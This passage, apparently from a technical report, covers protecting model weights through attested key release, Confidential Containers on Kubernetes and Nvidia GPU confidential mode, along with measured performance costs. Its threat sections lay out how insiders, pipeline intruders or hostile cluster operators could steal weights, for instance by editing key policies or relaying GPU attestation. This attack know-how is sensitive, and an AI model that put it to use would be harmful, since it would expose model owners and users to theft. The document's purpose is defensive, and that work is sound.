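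### Who can change the release policy

Attestation protects the data key only as long as the policy requires it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over an administrator's account at Amazon:

1. The thief finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which key protects them.
2. With one edit to the key's policy, the thief gains permission to decrypt.
3. The key service unwraps the data key for the thief, who decrypts the weights on any computer.

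The thief never touches a TEE or forges a report. For practical purposes, anyone who can edit the policy can decrypt the model.

AWS's *Default key policy* allows key administrators to manage a key but not to encrypt or decrypt with it. However, the same page warns that administrators can give themselves and others permissions that the policy doesn't list. People who manage a key's tags and aliases may also be able to control access to it.

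If the owner doesn't write a key policy, Amazon's default gives the owner's account full access to the key, including decryption without attestation. Adding a rule that lets the approved enclave decrypt doesn't remove that access, because Amazon allows a request if any rule permits it and none forbids it. The security scanner Prowler has a check, *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced*, that flags keys if any rule allows a sensitive operation without an attestation condition. Without that condition, an intruder on the server that hosts the enclave could use the server's own permissions to decrypt the data key.

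#### Deployment accounts

In an automated pipeline, each new release of the serving program has a new measurement, and the easiest way to keep deployments working is to let the pipeline's deployment account add that measurement to the policy. An intruder in the pipeline can then write a small program that prints the data key, add its measurement to the policy, and start it in a genuine TEE, without having to hide a backdoor in the source code or the build. Every attestation check passes, and the policy edit looks like a routine release, so it is less conspicuous than a rule that turns attestation off.

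A deployment script that creates its own keys normally keeps the right to edit their policies, even if nobody intended it to. When an account creates a key, AWS checks that the same account will be able to change the policy later, so that the key doesn't become unmanageable. It is safer for a separate account to create the key and for the deployment account to have no rights over it.

RAND's SL3 allows no more than 20 people to have the ability to copy a model's weights. That count should include everyone who can edit the release policy, log in as the deployment account, or change the scripts that account runs. In many companies, that group probably includes most of the engineers who maintain the pipeline.

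#### Limiting policy changes

The owner can require two people to approve each change to the release policy. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two approvals for updates to sensitive code, with no way to bypass them. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that handles the weights, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices can't push a change through overnight. A release policy should have the same protections. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise two-person approval for operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them.

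They suggest enforcing it with either an approval system or split knowledge, in which each person holds only part of a secret. For example, a four-bit key of 1011 can be split into a random share, 0110, and a second share, 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. Neither share alone reveals anything about the key, but XORing them recovers it. Splitting the key protects it better than an approval system that an administrator can reconfigure, but two people have to take part whenever the system uses the secret. This is workable for policy changes but impractical for servers that restart automatically.

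An advantage of running the key service inside a TEE is that the approval rule can be part of its measured code. The program might contain the public keys of five employees and accept a new policy only if three of them have signed it. If an administrator changes the program to skip this check, the modified program has a different measurement, and the running service will not release its keys to it.

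The policy could also stop listing individual measurements and accept any image with a valid provenance record from an attested build of the owner's repository. The pipeline could then release new versions without being able to approve an arbitrary program. But anyone who could get a malicious commit into the repository would get access to the weights, so the two-person rule would have to apply to commits.

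An owner using Microsoft's service can take the more drastic step of marking a policy as immutable, after which nobody can change it, according to Microsoft's *KeyReleasePolicy interface*. This stops the theft described above, but it also prevents the owner from tightening the policy, for example to withdraw access from a vulnerable release. If the policy names an exact measurement, every new image needs a new key.

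Amazon can still restore control of a key after a customer removes all the key's administrators. AWS tells customers who lock themselves out to contact its support team to regain access. RAND's irrecoverable key policy forbids this kind of backup route.

Nvidia recommends having a separate key-release authority maintain the reference values, the policy and the key service. In Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, this authority has no administrative access to the hosts or VMs by default. The separation keeps a corrupt host administrator from changing the policy and a corrupt key administrator from reaching the servers. A corrupt key administrator can still release a data key to an outsider who has a copy of the encrypted file, and Nvidia lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that its design does not protect against.

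### Logging and keeping the service offline

Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise the owner to log every use of the key service to decrypt weights. According to AWS's documentation, the owner can monitor attested requests in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. The log is easy to interpret because a server needs the data key only when it starts. If eight servers each restart once a week, the log should show about eight key releases a week, and a ninth needs an explanation. Policy changes and requests without attestation should trigger an immediate alert.

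Logging key releases can't undo a theft, because a thief who obtains the key once can decrypt the whole file offline before anyone reads the log entry. The log is also less useful if the same administrator controls both it and the key. At SL4, RAND requires hardware that prevents anyone from editing the logs, such as a one-way link to a separate network.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a server has to decrypt the weights. Running servers keep working because they have the data key or the decrypted weights in memory. A thief who takes over an account while the service is offline can't request the key. But a server that crashes during that time can't restart until somebody reconnects the service, and the owner can't add servers automatically when demand rises.

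Releasing the key only to an attested workload works best with a key service that the owner can physically unplug. On Amazon Web Services, the nearest equivalent is to disable the key between deployments, but the default administrator role has permission to re-enable it.

### Key rotation and stolen ciphertext

Replacing the key-encryption key takes little compute because the service only unwraps the 32-byte data key with the old key and wraps it with the new one, leaving the 140 GB of weights unchanged. Key services usually keep old versions of the key-encryption key so that they can still unwrap older data keys. The owner is therefore protected against a leak of an old version only after rewrapping every data key wrapped with it and destroying that version.

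Replacing the data key means decrypting and re-encrypting all the weights, which has to happen inside a TEE because the weights are readable in between. It is simplest to replace the key when the owner releases new weights, since they need encrypting anyway, and a leaked key then exposes only one release.

Neither kind of rotation helps if a thief already has both the encrypted weights and their data key. A thief with only the encrypted weights can keep them and unwrap the data key if the key service is breached, say, two years later and still holds the old key-encryption key. The owner can prevent this by destroying the key-encryption key once the release is no longer in use and no other data key depends on it. The owner must also destroy any backups of the data key.

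An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could also recover the data key from recorded network traffic. The reply in step 6 of the protocol contains the data key, encrypted to the program's public key. AWS allows only RSA-OAEP for this encryption, and Microsoft's protocol also uses an RSA key. The attacker would first have to break the TLS encryption around the reply, then break RSA. AES with a 32-byte key, which protects the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, should resist a quantum attack much better.

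Some vendors already offer a replacement for RSA for this key exchange. BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds* (2026) describes a product that exchanges keys with ML-KEM, a method designed to resist quantum computers. The risk that someone will record the exchange and decrypt it later is minor for an ordinary commercial model, which will probably be obsolete by then. It matters more for a model whose abilities would still be dangerous in ten or twenty years.

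## Deploying attested workloads on Kubernetes

Most companies use Kubernetes to start the serving program on each rented server, restart it after a crash and replace it when a new release comes out. Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs software across a group of machines (a cluster). It runs programs in pods, each of which holds one or more containers. An engineer submits a file called a manifest, which describes a pod and the number of copies to run. A set of central services, the control plane, assigns each pod to a machine (a node) and starts a replacement when a pod fails.

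The control plane also supplies each pod's settings, storage and network connections, and an administrator can use `kubectl exec` to run any program inside a running container. On a rented cluster, the untrusted host controls all of this.

Confidential Containers is an open-source project designed to let users run pods on Kubernetes without having to trust it. It puts each pod in its own confidential VM using Kata Containers, an existing project that runs pods in lightweight VMs. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Summary*, the control plane can then schedule, route, monitor and recover the pod, but cannot read the model or users' prompts.

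### Why a pod is hard to measure

Every pod's VM starts from the same guest image, which contains a kernel and a small file system. The VM receives the container image later, along with whatever settings the control plane supplies. A pod that serves the model and a pod that prints the model's key therefore have the same launch measurement.

A 2025 talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, described the usual solution. The VM contains a policy that limits what the host can do after launch, and the attestation report includes a hash of that policy. The verifier checks the hash and relies on the policy for everything else. The speaker called this approach viable but "maybe not fully adequate".

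Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* describes a configuration file that contains the policy and the address of the project's key service, called the key broker. The owner compresses this init-data and attaches it to the manifest, so it passes through the control plane on its way to the pod.

### A launch step by step

Nvidia and Edgeless Systems, whose Contrast software also uses Kata, describe much the same sequence:

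1. The owner submits a manifest that names a confidential runtime class, the setting that selects Kata instead of ordinary containers.
2. The control plane chooses a node with suitable hardware. Kata starts a confidential VM there and writes the hash of the init-data into a field that is fixed at launch (HOSTDATA on SEV-SNP, MRCONFIGID on TDX).
3. A program inside the VM hashes the init-data it received and compares the result with that field. If they differ, the pod doesn't start.
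4. The host asks the Kata agent, a program inside the VM that manages containers, to create the serving container. The agent checks the request against its policy.
5. The VM downloads the container image, checks its signature and unpacks it in encrypted memory. The host's own image store plays no part.
6. When the serving program needs the data key, an attestation agent in the VM sends an attestation report to the key broker. If the report passes, the broker returns the key by the release protocol described earlier.
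7. The program decrypts the weights and starts accepting requests.

If the serving code is secret, the owner can also encrypt the container image, as Red Hat's *AI meets security* describes. The VM must then contact the key broker earlier, because it needs the key to unpack the image.

### What the host may ask the agent to do

The agent's policy has a rule for each kind of request, such as creating a container, running a command in one, or copying files in or out. If the policy denies requests to run commands, `kubectl exec` fails even for an administrator with full cluster privileges.

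The sample policy in the Confidential Containers documentation allows a container if one of its storage entries is a specific version of the Nginx web server. It blocks every command except `whoami`, but its rule for creating containers doesn't check the start-up command, the environment variables or any additional mounts. A hostile control plane could therefore start the approved image with a shell command instead of the web server. An owner who copied the sample for a model server would have approved the right files without controlling how they run.

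The documentation recommends using genpolicy to generate a policy from the finished manifest, then reviewing the result. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns against using the permissive default policy in production and says that owners must at least disable command requests. A Red Hat development ticket, *Implement 'Secure by Default' Kata Agent Policy for all CoCo Deployments*, marks the change to a restrictive default as done for release 1.11. The configuration guide still contains the warning, so supplying an explicit policy is safest.

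### Trustee and its policies

Trustee, the project's key broker, consists of three services. Nvidia's *Attestation* describes a key broker service that talks to pods and hands out secrets, an attestation service that checks reports, and a third service that stores the reference values. Confidential Containers' *Policies* distinguishes the agent's policy from two others that Trustee applies:

| Policy | Where it applies | What it controls |
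|---|---|---|
| Agent policy | Inside the pod's VM | What the host may ask the agent to do |
| Attestation policy | Trustee's attestation service | How to judge the hardware's evidence |
| Resource policy | Trustee's key broker service | Which workload may receive which secret |

Trustee's default, which is to refuse only requests without valid evidence from a TEE, is too weak to protect a model. An attacker who controls the cluster could write new init-data with a permissive agent policy and start the genuine guest image with the new file's hash in the launch field. The start-up check would pass because the file matches the hash. The attacker could then open a shell in the pod and request the data key with a valid report from a genuine TEE.

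To stop this, the resource policy has to name the exact init-data hash the owner approved. According to Confidential Containers, resource policies "can" check the init-data, so the owner has to write the rule.

### From merge to rollout

A new release of the serving program changes its container image's digest, the hash that identifies the image. The digest appears in the agent policy, so the policy and the init-data hash change too. The VM's launch measurement stays the same unless someone updates the guest image.

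In an automated pipeline, the steps would run in this order:

1. An engineer merges a change, and the pipeline builds, signs and uploads the container image.
2. The pipeline writes the image's digest into the manifest, runs genpolicy and computes the init-data hash.
3. The pipeline starts the release on a test cluster, where a test broker holds a harmless key.
4. Two people approve the release. An account that the pipeline doesn't control adds the new hash to the production broker's resource policy.
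5. Kubernetes replaces the old pods a few at a time.
6. Once the last old pod has stopped, the owner removes the old hash.

The test in step 3 should include launches that ought to fail. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists several, including an unapproved image, a changed manifest and an attempt to open a shell. One test requests the wrong runtime class, because a hostile control plane can run the pod as an ordinary container. Such a pod has no hardware to sign a report, so it should never receive the key.

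Red Hat describes a pipeline with no approval step. A single `git push` builds and signs the image, generates a provenance record and registers the reference values with Trustee "without further human intervention". This is convenient for developers, but anyone who can push to the branch has the same power as a deployment account that can edit the release policy. Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* is stricter. After a change to a measured component, the broker withholds production keys until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement.

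Mistakes in the order of these steps can cause either an outage or a leak:

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting the rollout before the broker accepts the new hash | New pods get no key and restart repeatedly |
| Adding the new hash before anyone approves the release | Unreviewed code can obtain the key, and nothing appears to be wrong |
| Changing the manifest after running genpolicy | The agent refuses to create the container |
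| Removing the old hash during the rollout | Old pods keep serving but can't restart, and the owner can't roll back |
| Updating a node's firmware before registering its new values | Pods on that node fail when they next start |

Most of these mistakes stop the service, so somebody notices them quickly. Adding the hash too early is more dangerous because every pod starts normally.

A pod that is refused its key usually ends up in CrashLoopBackOff, a state in which Kubernetes keeps restarting it at growing intervals of up to five minutes. In a gradual rollout, the old pods keep serving users. If the owner has set Kubernetes to stop all the old pods first, the service goes down.

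An owner could have the agent policy accept any image signed by the pipeline. The init-data hash would then rarely change, so the owner would not need to edit the resource policy for each release. But old releases with known flaws would still have valid signatures, and anyone who obtained the signing key could get the weights.

### Restarts, scaling and the key broker

Each new pod is a new VM and has to request the key again, so a key broker outage has the same effect as deliberately taking a key service offline.

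Suppose eight pods each restart once a week at random times. A one-hour outage of the broker has about a 5% chance of catching a restart, and a 24-hour outage would disable about one pod on average. The main danger is an event that restarts all the pods at once, such as a power cut. If the broker runs on the same cluster, it goes down with them and has to recover before they can start. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* leaves the operator to arrange backup copies of Trustee, which the tested release doesn't cover.

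The broker depends on certificates and revocation data from the chip makers. If these expire or the broker can't fetch them, attestation fails even though neither the pod nor the hardware has changed. A local cache protects against short interruptions.

Start-up time also limits automatic scaling. Ordinary pods on a node can share one stored copy of an image, but a confidential pod downloads and unpacks its own. Nvidia warns that large images can exceed the default two-minute limit. Moving 140 GB over a 10-gigabit connection takes 112 seconds, leaving eight seconds to decrypt and unpack it. It is therefore better to keep the weights out of the image and have the program fetch them separately. Even then, a new pod will take minutes to be ready, so an owner who expects sudden demand needs spare pods already running.

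### Machine learning platforms since 2024

Machine learning teams use Kubernetes to serve models and to run pipeline tools, which chain together steps such as data cleaning, training and evaluation. In *Aligning Confidential Computing with Cloud-native ML Platforms* (2024), Ruocco, Porter and colleagues at IBM Research identified five conflicts between these tools and Confidential Containers, which had not yet reached version 1.0.

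| Conflict in February 2024 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The software needs special hardware and kernels, and GPU support was new | Nvidia's first production release, in May 2026, supports several of its data-centre GPUs |
| Each pod needs its own VM, which is awkward when the nodes are VMs themselves | A workaround called peer pods, which already existed, creates the pod's VM outside the node; Nvidia's design requires physical servers |
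| Pipeline tools had no setting for requesting a confidential environment | Cluster tools can add the settings automatically |
| Features such as cached steps may be unsafe | Owners still have to restrict them |
| Tools did not protect the steps or the data passing between them | Encrypted images and volumes are available, but each step has to use them |

Amazon's SageMaker can cache a step's result and reuse it. This saves computing time, but the host controls the storage and could return an old or altered result. Ruocco and colleagues suggested dropping or modifying such features. Shared storage raises a similar problem, so when one step writes a dataset for the next, the platform has to encrypt the shared volume, and both steps have to attest themselves to get its key.

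Automation has improved more than the pipeline tools. CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers CoCo Infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) uses Kyverno, a tool that applies rules to a cluster, to make Confidential Containers pods easier to deploy. Kyverno runs on the untrusted side, so CNCF stresses that the application's owner still has to verify everything by attestation. Among the pipeline tools, Atlas is a start but still a prototype.

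Monitoring received little attention in 2024. Ruocco and colleagues mentioned it only as one possible pipeline step. Nvidia now recommends that operators collect response times, GPU use and error types, but not prompts, answers or keys, and that they keep logging of users' data off by default. The program inside the pod has to enforce these limits, because anything it writes to an ordinary log leaves the TEE.

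### Nvidia's architecture for customers' own servers

Nvidia's *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Kubernetes* (2026) covers models that run on the customer's own machines rather than on a rented server. For example, a hospital may want to run another company's secret model on its own cluster. The hospital's staff operate the cluster, so the model provider wants to hide the weights from them, and the hospital wants to keep patient records from the provider. The paper's introduction presents this arrangement as an improvement on hosted services, which protect the provider's model, and on openly published weights, which let customers keep their data private.

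The model provider sends a signed container image and encrypted weights, and sets the conditions for releasing the key. A confidential computing supplier provides the guest image and attestation software, and the hospital runs Kubernetes. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a separate version of the architecture for ordinary confidential VMs, in which the provider builds the whole guest image. With Kubernetes, the provider has to accept a guest image that someone else built and check its measurement.

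Registering reference values is the weakest part of the Kubernetes version. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the software supplier and the platform operator register these values before Kubernetes schedules the pod. The hospital is the platform operator in the example, so if its staff could register values without the provider's approval, they could approve their own image and receive the model's key.

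The provider can prevent this by keeping control of the resource policy, or by running the key broker on its own premises. With a remote broker, the hospital can't restart the model when its connection to the provider fails. A broker at the hospital avoids that problem but has to be protected from the hospital's administrators, for instance by running it in another TEE.

The hospital also has the servers in its own building. Nvidia excludes most physical attacks from its threat model and says the machines should be in physically secure data centres. A secure data centre protects the model from outsiders, but not from a customer who owns it. For now, the architecture suits customers whom the provider trusts not to tamper with the hardware.

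Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes version 1.0.0 as validated for production use in regulated industries. Red Hat's equivalent for GPUs is still a "Technology Preview". A 140 GB model needs at least two H100s, and Nvidia requires a VM with more than one GPU to take every GPU in the server. On an eight-GPU server, the hospital would have to give all eight GPUs to one pod and add capacity one server at a time.

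### Inputs the operator still controls

Attestation can show that the right program started with the right policy, but the program still receives data from the cluster while it runs. Nvidia treats environment variables and ConfigMaps (configuration files that Kubernetes supplies to a pod) as untrusted unless they arrive as sealed secrets, which Trustee releases only after attestation.

| Input | What a hostile operator could do | Protection |
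|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Turn on detailed logging, or remove a setting that turns it off | Fix the values in the image or agent policy, and make the program's defaults safe |
| ConfigMaps | Replace the list of users allowed to call the model | Put the file in the measured image or send it as a sealed secret |
| Mounted volumes | Swap or roll back files, or collect secrets that the program writes there | Encrypt the volume, check files against a signed manifest, and restrict mounts in the agent policy |
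| Choice of containers | Leave out a helper container that filters requests | Put essential checks in the serving program |
| Network routes | Redirect, record or block traffic | Use attested TLS that ends inside the pod |

Edgeless Systems lists three gaps in the checks made by Contrast's generated agent policy. The host can start containers in any order or omit them, it can leave out environment variables that the policy expects, and the checks don't cover the contents of volumes other than the container's main file system. A program that logs prompts unless it finds `LOG_PROMPTS=off` would therefore be unsafe even if the approved manifest included that setting. The program should refuse to start when the variable is missing, or keep logging off until it receives an authenticated instruction to turn it on.

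Encryption alone doesn't stop an operator from restoring an old copy of a volume, because the old copy still decrypts correctly. The signed manifest solves this for the weights if the measured configuration specifies the expected release. Data that changes while the service runs, such as a list of blocked users, needs a version number that the program can check somewhere outside the operator's control.

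Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* leaves network connections outside the trust boundary, so applications have to set up their own secure channels. Where those channels end depends on which party needs the protection. On a rented cluster, they have to end inside the pod. The hospital may decrypt traffic at its own gateway before it reaches the pod, since the prompts are its own data.

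The hospital also needs to stop the provider's program from sending patient records out. Nvidia's configuration profile allows outgoing connections only to the key broker, the image registry and the service that supplies attestation certificates. The hospital can enforce this limit because it runs the network. But it can also change the limit at any time, so the limit doesn't protect the model provider from the hospital.

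## Extending protection to GPUs, and what it costs

A confidential VM protects the decrypted weights in main memory, but the serving program has to copy all 140 GB to the GPUs before it can answer prompts, and it sends every user's prompt there too. A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, connected to the processor through PCIe, the standard link for add-in cards, which lies outside the processor's TEE.

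Disks and network cards are less of a problem than GPUs because the VM can encrypt data before sending it to them, and they never need to read it. A GPU needs unencrypted data for its calculations. On an ordinary server, administrators can also read a GPU's memory and change its control registers over PCIe, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. If the GPU had no protection of its own, a hostile host could read the model's weights once they were loaded into GPU memory.

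### Two ways to include a GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend a TEE's protection to a GPU. The GPU can have its own protected mode, in which it decrypts incoming data, blocks outside access to its memory, turns off debugging and signs an attestation report. Alternatively, the processor or hypervisor can reserve an ordinary GPU for the TEE, but data then travels between the processor and the GPU unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this second option "not airtight". Anyone who fits a bus analyser, a common tool for testing hardware, between the processor and the GPU can record the model's weights as they load.

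Nvidia's GPUs keep the confidential VM in the TCB. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), an H100 needs a host processor with its own TEE, such as SEV-SNP or TDX. A driver in the confidential VM controls the GPU, so an intruder in the VM can also get at everything on the GPU. In principle, a GPU with a protected mode could receive the model's key directly from the key service, and the processor would only forward data it couldn't read. This would remove the confidential VM from the TCB.

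### Nvidia's confidential mode, step by step

The sequence below combines Gu and colleagues' experiments with Nvidia's own description in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200, and its successor, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300.

1. The host turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU, because the setting takes effect only after a reset.
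2. The GPU starts, and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
3. A firewall inside the GPU blocks the host from most control registers and from a protected region that covers most of the GPU's memory.
4. The driver in the confidential VM and the GPU's firmware carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives both the same secret without revealing it to an eavesdropper. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, for different tasks and directions.
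5. Software in the VM requests the GPU's attestation report and checks it.
6. If the report passes, the software marks the GPU as ready, and programs can start using it.
7. At shutdown, the GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory before the host can see it again.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's whole register space, four bytes at a time, from the host. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 1,042 reads (0.02%) did.

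The evidence in step 5 starts with a private identity key that Nvidia burns into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU mixes a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key, which it uses to sign the report. Five certificates link that key to Nvidia's root certificate. The checking software uses its own copy of the root, so a compromised driver can't supply a false one. The report has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings. The software compares them with reference values from Nvidia and uses another Nvidia service to check whether any certificate has been revoked.

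The GPU still can't read the VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the weights with AES-GCM and puts them in a **bounce buffer**, an area of memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the encrypted data, checks its tag and decrypts it into the protected region. The model's outputs return the same way. Each side forms the nonce from its own message counter, so if the host replays an old message, the tag doesn't match.

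Confidential mode disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. The server's remote management controller can read only the card's general health. Nvidia provides a developer mode that keeps the encryption but restores the counters. An owner's release policy should reject a GPU in this mode, as it rejects a VM with debugging on.

### Which memory is encrypted

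Verma and Drean (2026) state in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the weights are readable in the GPU's own memory in both generations, and that only the firewall prevents the host from accessing them. They work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference.

| Location | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory of the VM | Encrypted by the processor | Encrypted by the processor |
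| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | Encrypted by the driver and the GPU | Encrypted by the driver and the GPU |
| GPU memory | Readable, behind a firewall | Readable, behind a firewall |
| Links between GPUs | Readable | Encrypted by the GPUs |

Accounts differ on whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell added this encryption, but no cloud company offered a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode when the paper appeared. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe new encryption only for the links, which supports Verma and Drean's account.

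A working firewall is as good as encryption against an attacker who uses only software. That isn't true against an attacker with physical access, but GPU memory sits in the same sealed package as the GPU chip. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe it would probably destroy the silicon. Main memory needs encryption more because it comes in modules that anyone with physical access can unplug.

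### Several GPUs

The example model needs at least two H100s, but the first software releases allowed only one confidential GPU per VM. Nvidia later added Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches connecting them to a single confidential VM. This mode saves time by not encrypting traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, but attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

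The host can't read NVLink traffic through ordinary software, but someone who taps the links or switches could. When several GPUs share a model, each usually keeps its part of the weights and sends the others intermediate results, which are computed from users' prompts. Tapping NVLink would therefore threaten users' data more directly than the model owner's weights.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, for up to eight GPUs in a VM. The switches no longer have to be trusted, but because they can't read the encrypted data, they can't add up the GPUs' partial results in transit, and the GPUs have to do it themselves.

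An owner can avoid these links by renting a newer GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the company Confidential.ai measured 183 GB of usable memory on a B200. The 140 GB of weights would fit on one, leaving about 43 GB for users' requests.

### Checking the CPU and GPU together

A key service that checked only the CPU's report could release the model's key to a VM whose GPU has confidential mode turned off. The host could then read the weights from the GPU's memory. If the service checked only the GPU's report, the host could attach a genuine GPU in confidential mode to an ordinary VM. The driver in that VM would hold the session keys, and the host could read them along with the weights.

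Checking both reports separately isn't enough either. Suppose an attacker gives an approved confidential VM an unprotected GPU and forwards the VM's requests for GPU evidence to a protected GPU in another server. Both reports are genuine and fresh, so a nonce alone doesn't stop this attack, just as it doesn't stop the relay attack on attested TLS. If the software in the VM doesn't detect that the evidence came from a different GPU, the key service releases the key and the weights go to the unprotected GPU.

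In Nvidia's workflow for Confidential Containers, an agent inside the VM collects the evidence from both devices, and the attestation service can pass the GPU's part to Nvidia's own verifier. The agent could bind the reports together like this:

1. It passes the key service's nonce to every GPU, and on Hopper to every switch.
2. It accepts a GPU's report only from the device with which the driver has agreed session keys.
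3. It hashes all these reports together with the nonce and the VM's public key, and puts the result in the free field of the CPU's report.
4. The key service checks every report and recomputes the hash.

The CPU's signature then covers the GPU evidence, and the VM's measurement shows that approved code performed step 2. But all of this depends on the CPU's report, and attackers with physical access have forged such reports and used them to pass GPU checks.

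### Independent analysis and closed firmware

Gu and colleagues traced six routes by which data passes between an H100 and the VM. They found no way to read weights or prompts, but several routes expose more than they should:

| Route | What a hostile host can learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's controller | Headers are readable, and the host may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
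| Memory transfers through the controller | The time taken reveals roughly how much data moved |
| Fault messages | A counter shows when a memory fault occurs |
| Shared memory management | Some queue positions and completion signals are unprotected |
| Memory wiping | The host can see the commands and tamper with the signal that wiping has finished |
| Programs that run on the GPU | Unknown, because Nvidia's software is closed |

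The host can easily find the command headers by searching memory one page at a time for the table of their addresses, which begins with the table's own address. The commands themselves are encrypted, and the GPU rejects altered ones. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the headers too. They tested single H100s with driver versions 550 and 570, so their results may not hold for Blackwell or for newer drivers.

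The route in the last row of the table matters most for the example because the weights and prompts take it. Gu and colleagues saw the software request encryption keys and call encryption functions, but could only infer what it protected. They also could not establish what the 1,042 readable registers do.

GPU attestation can't fill this gap. It shows that the firmware matches Nvidia's reference values, but outsiders can't rebuild the firmware from source. Part of Nvidia's closed software also runs inside the confidential VM. Even if an owner publishes the serving program and makes every build reproducible, users still have to trust code that nobody outside Nvidia can inspect.

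### Measured costs

The performance loss from confidential mode varies so much that a single percentage is nearly useless. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports moderate losses on a rented Google server. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports small losses on B300s, while Verma and Drean found large ones on the same GPU model. Each test below compares confidential mode with ordinary mode on the same type of hardware. "Adapted" means that the inference engine, the software that runs the model, was modified for confidential mode.

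| Test | Model and GPUs | Load | Adapted | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, one H100 | 10 requests per second | Not stated | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, one H100 | 5 requests per second | Not stated | 17.5% |
| Confidential.ai | Qwen3-8B, one B200 | 16–64 requests at once | No | 34–39% |
| Confidential.ai | Qwen2.5-72B, compressed, one B200 | 1–32 requests at once | Yes | Under 1% |
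| Confidential.ai | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), eight B200s | 32 requests at once | Yes | 2.8–3.6% |
| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6, eight B300s | 1 request | No | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6, eight B300s | 32 requests at once | No | 30% |
| Nvidia | Qwen3.5-397B, B300s | 4–256 requests at once | Yes | 1.0–7.5% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a percentage of the slower, confidential result. The table instead uses ordinary mode as the baseline for every loss.

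Nvidia's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 test settings reached that, and the average loss was 3.9%. Nvidia, Tinfoil and Confidential.ai all sell confidential computing products, and many of the results come from single runs. Even so, the gap between adapted and unadapted engines is far larger than the likely error.

Users also wait longer for an answer to begin. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the average time to first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for Qwen3-30B. Confidential.ai measured a 58% increase for Qwen3-8B, from 259 to 409 milliseconds, with an unadapted engine and 64 simultaneous requests. The increase was only 4–10% for Nemotron-120B, a larger model whose design avoids the main software problem.

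Average slowdowns understate the delay when a server is nearly full. In a separate test with 32 requests always in progress, Qwen3-30B's median time to first token was 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode and 20.8 seconds in confidential mode. The confidential server had reached its limit and requests were queuing, while the ordinary server still had some capacity left. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity on a single H100 and then testing with real traffic.

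### Why transfers cost more than computation

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode, but lost 13–27% of its throughput when serving a language model. The GPU computes on unencrypted data in its own memory, so encryption hardly affects the arithmetic. The delays come from communication with the CPU and other GPUs.

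To generate each token, the processor sends the GPU a series of commands. Confidential.ai found that each command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45, an increase of about 12. It tested Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 with eight requests at once, using the popular engine vLLM. The engine sent about 185 commands per step, and each step produced one token for every request:

- Ordinary mode: 4.51 milliseconds per step, or 1,772 tokens per second in total.
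- Added delay: 185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.28 milliseconds.
- Confidential mode: 6.79 milliseconds per step, or 1,179 tokens per second.

Throughput fell by a third, although encryption used only 0.5% of the processor's time. The engine can avoid most of the delay by recording the sequence of commands and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41x to 1.04x.

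Reading results back from the GPU also slows token generation. After each step, the CPU has to read the new token from the GPU. Normally it prepares the next step in the meantime, but in confidential mode the read can block it, leaving the GPU idle. Engines adapted for confidential mode move the read to a separate thread. On one GPU, this reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as in ordinary mode.

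These delays are roughly fixed for each step, so they matter less when a step contains more work. *EnclaveX* (2026) found on an H200 that the penalty shrank as batches and inputs grew. Verma and Drean ran Gemma 4 31B on a B300 with eight requests at once, and found that the penalty fell from 22% with short prompts and answers to 11% with long ones. Techniques that add round trips increase the penalty. Speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, roughly tripled it on a single GPU.

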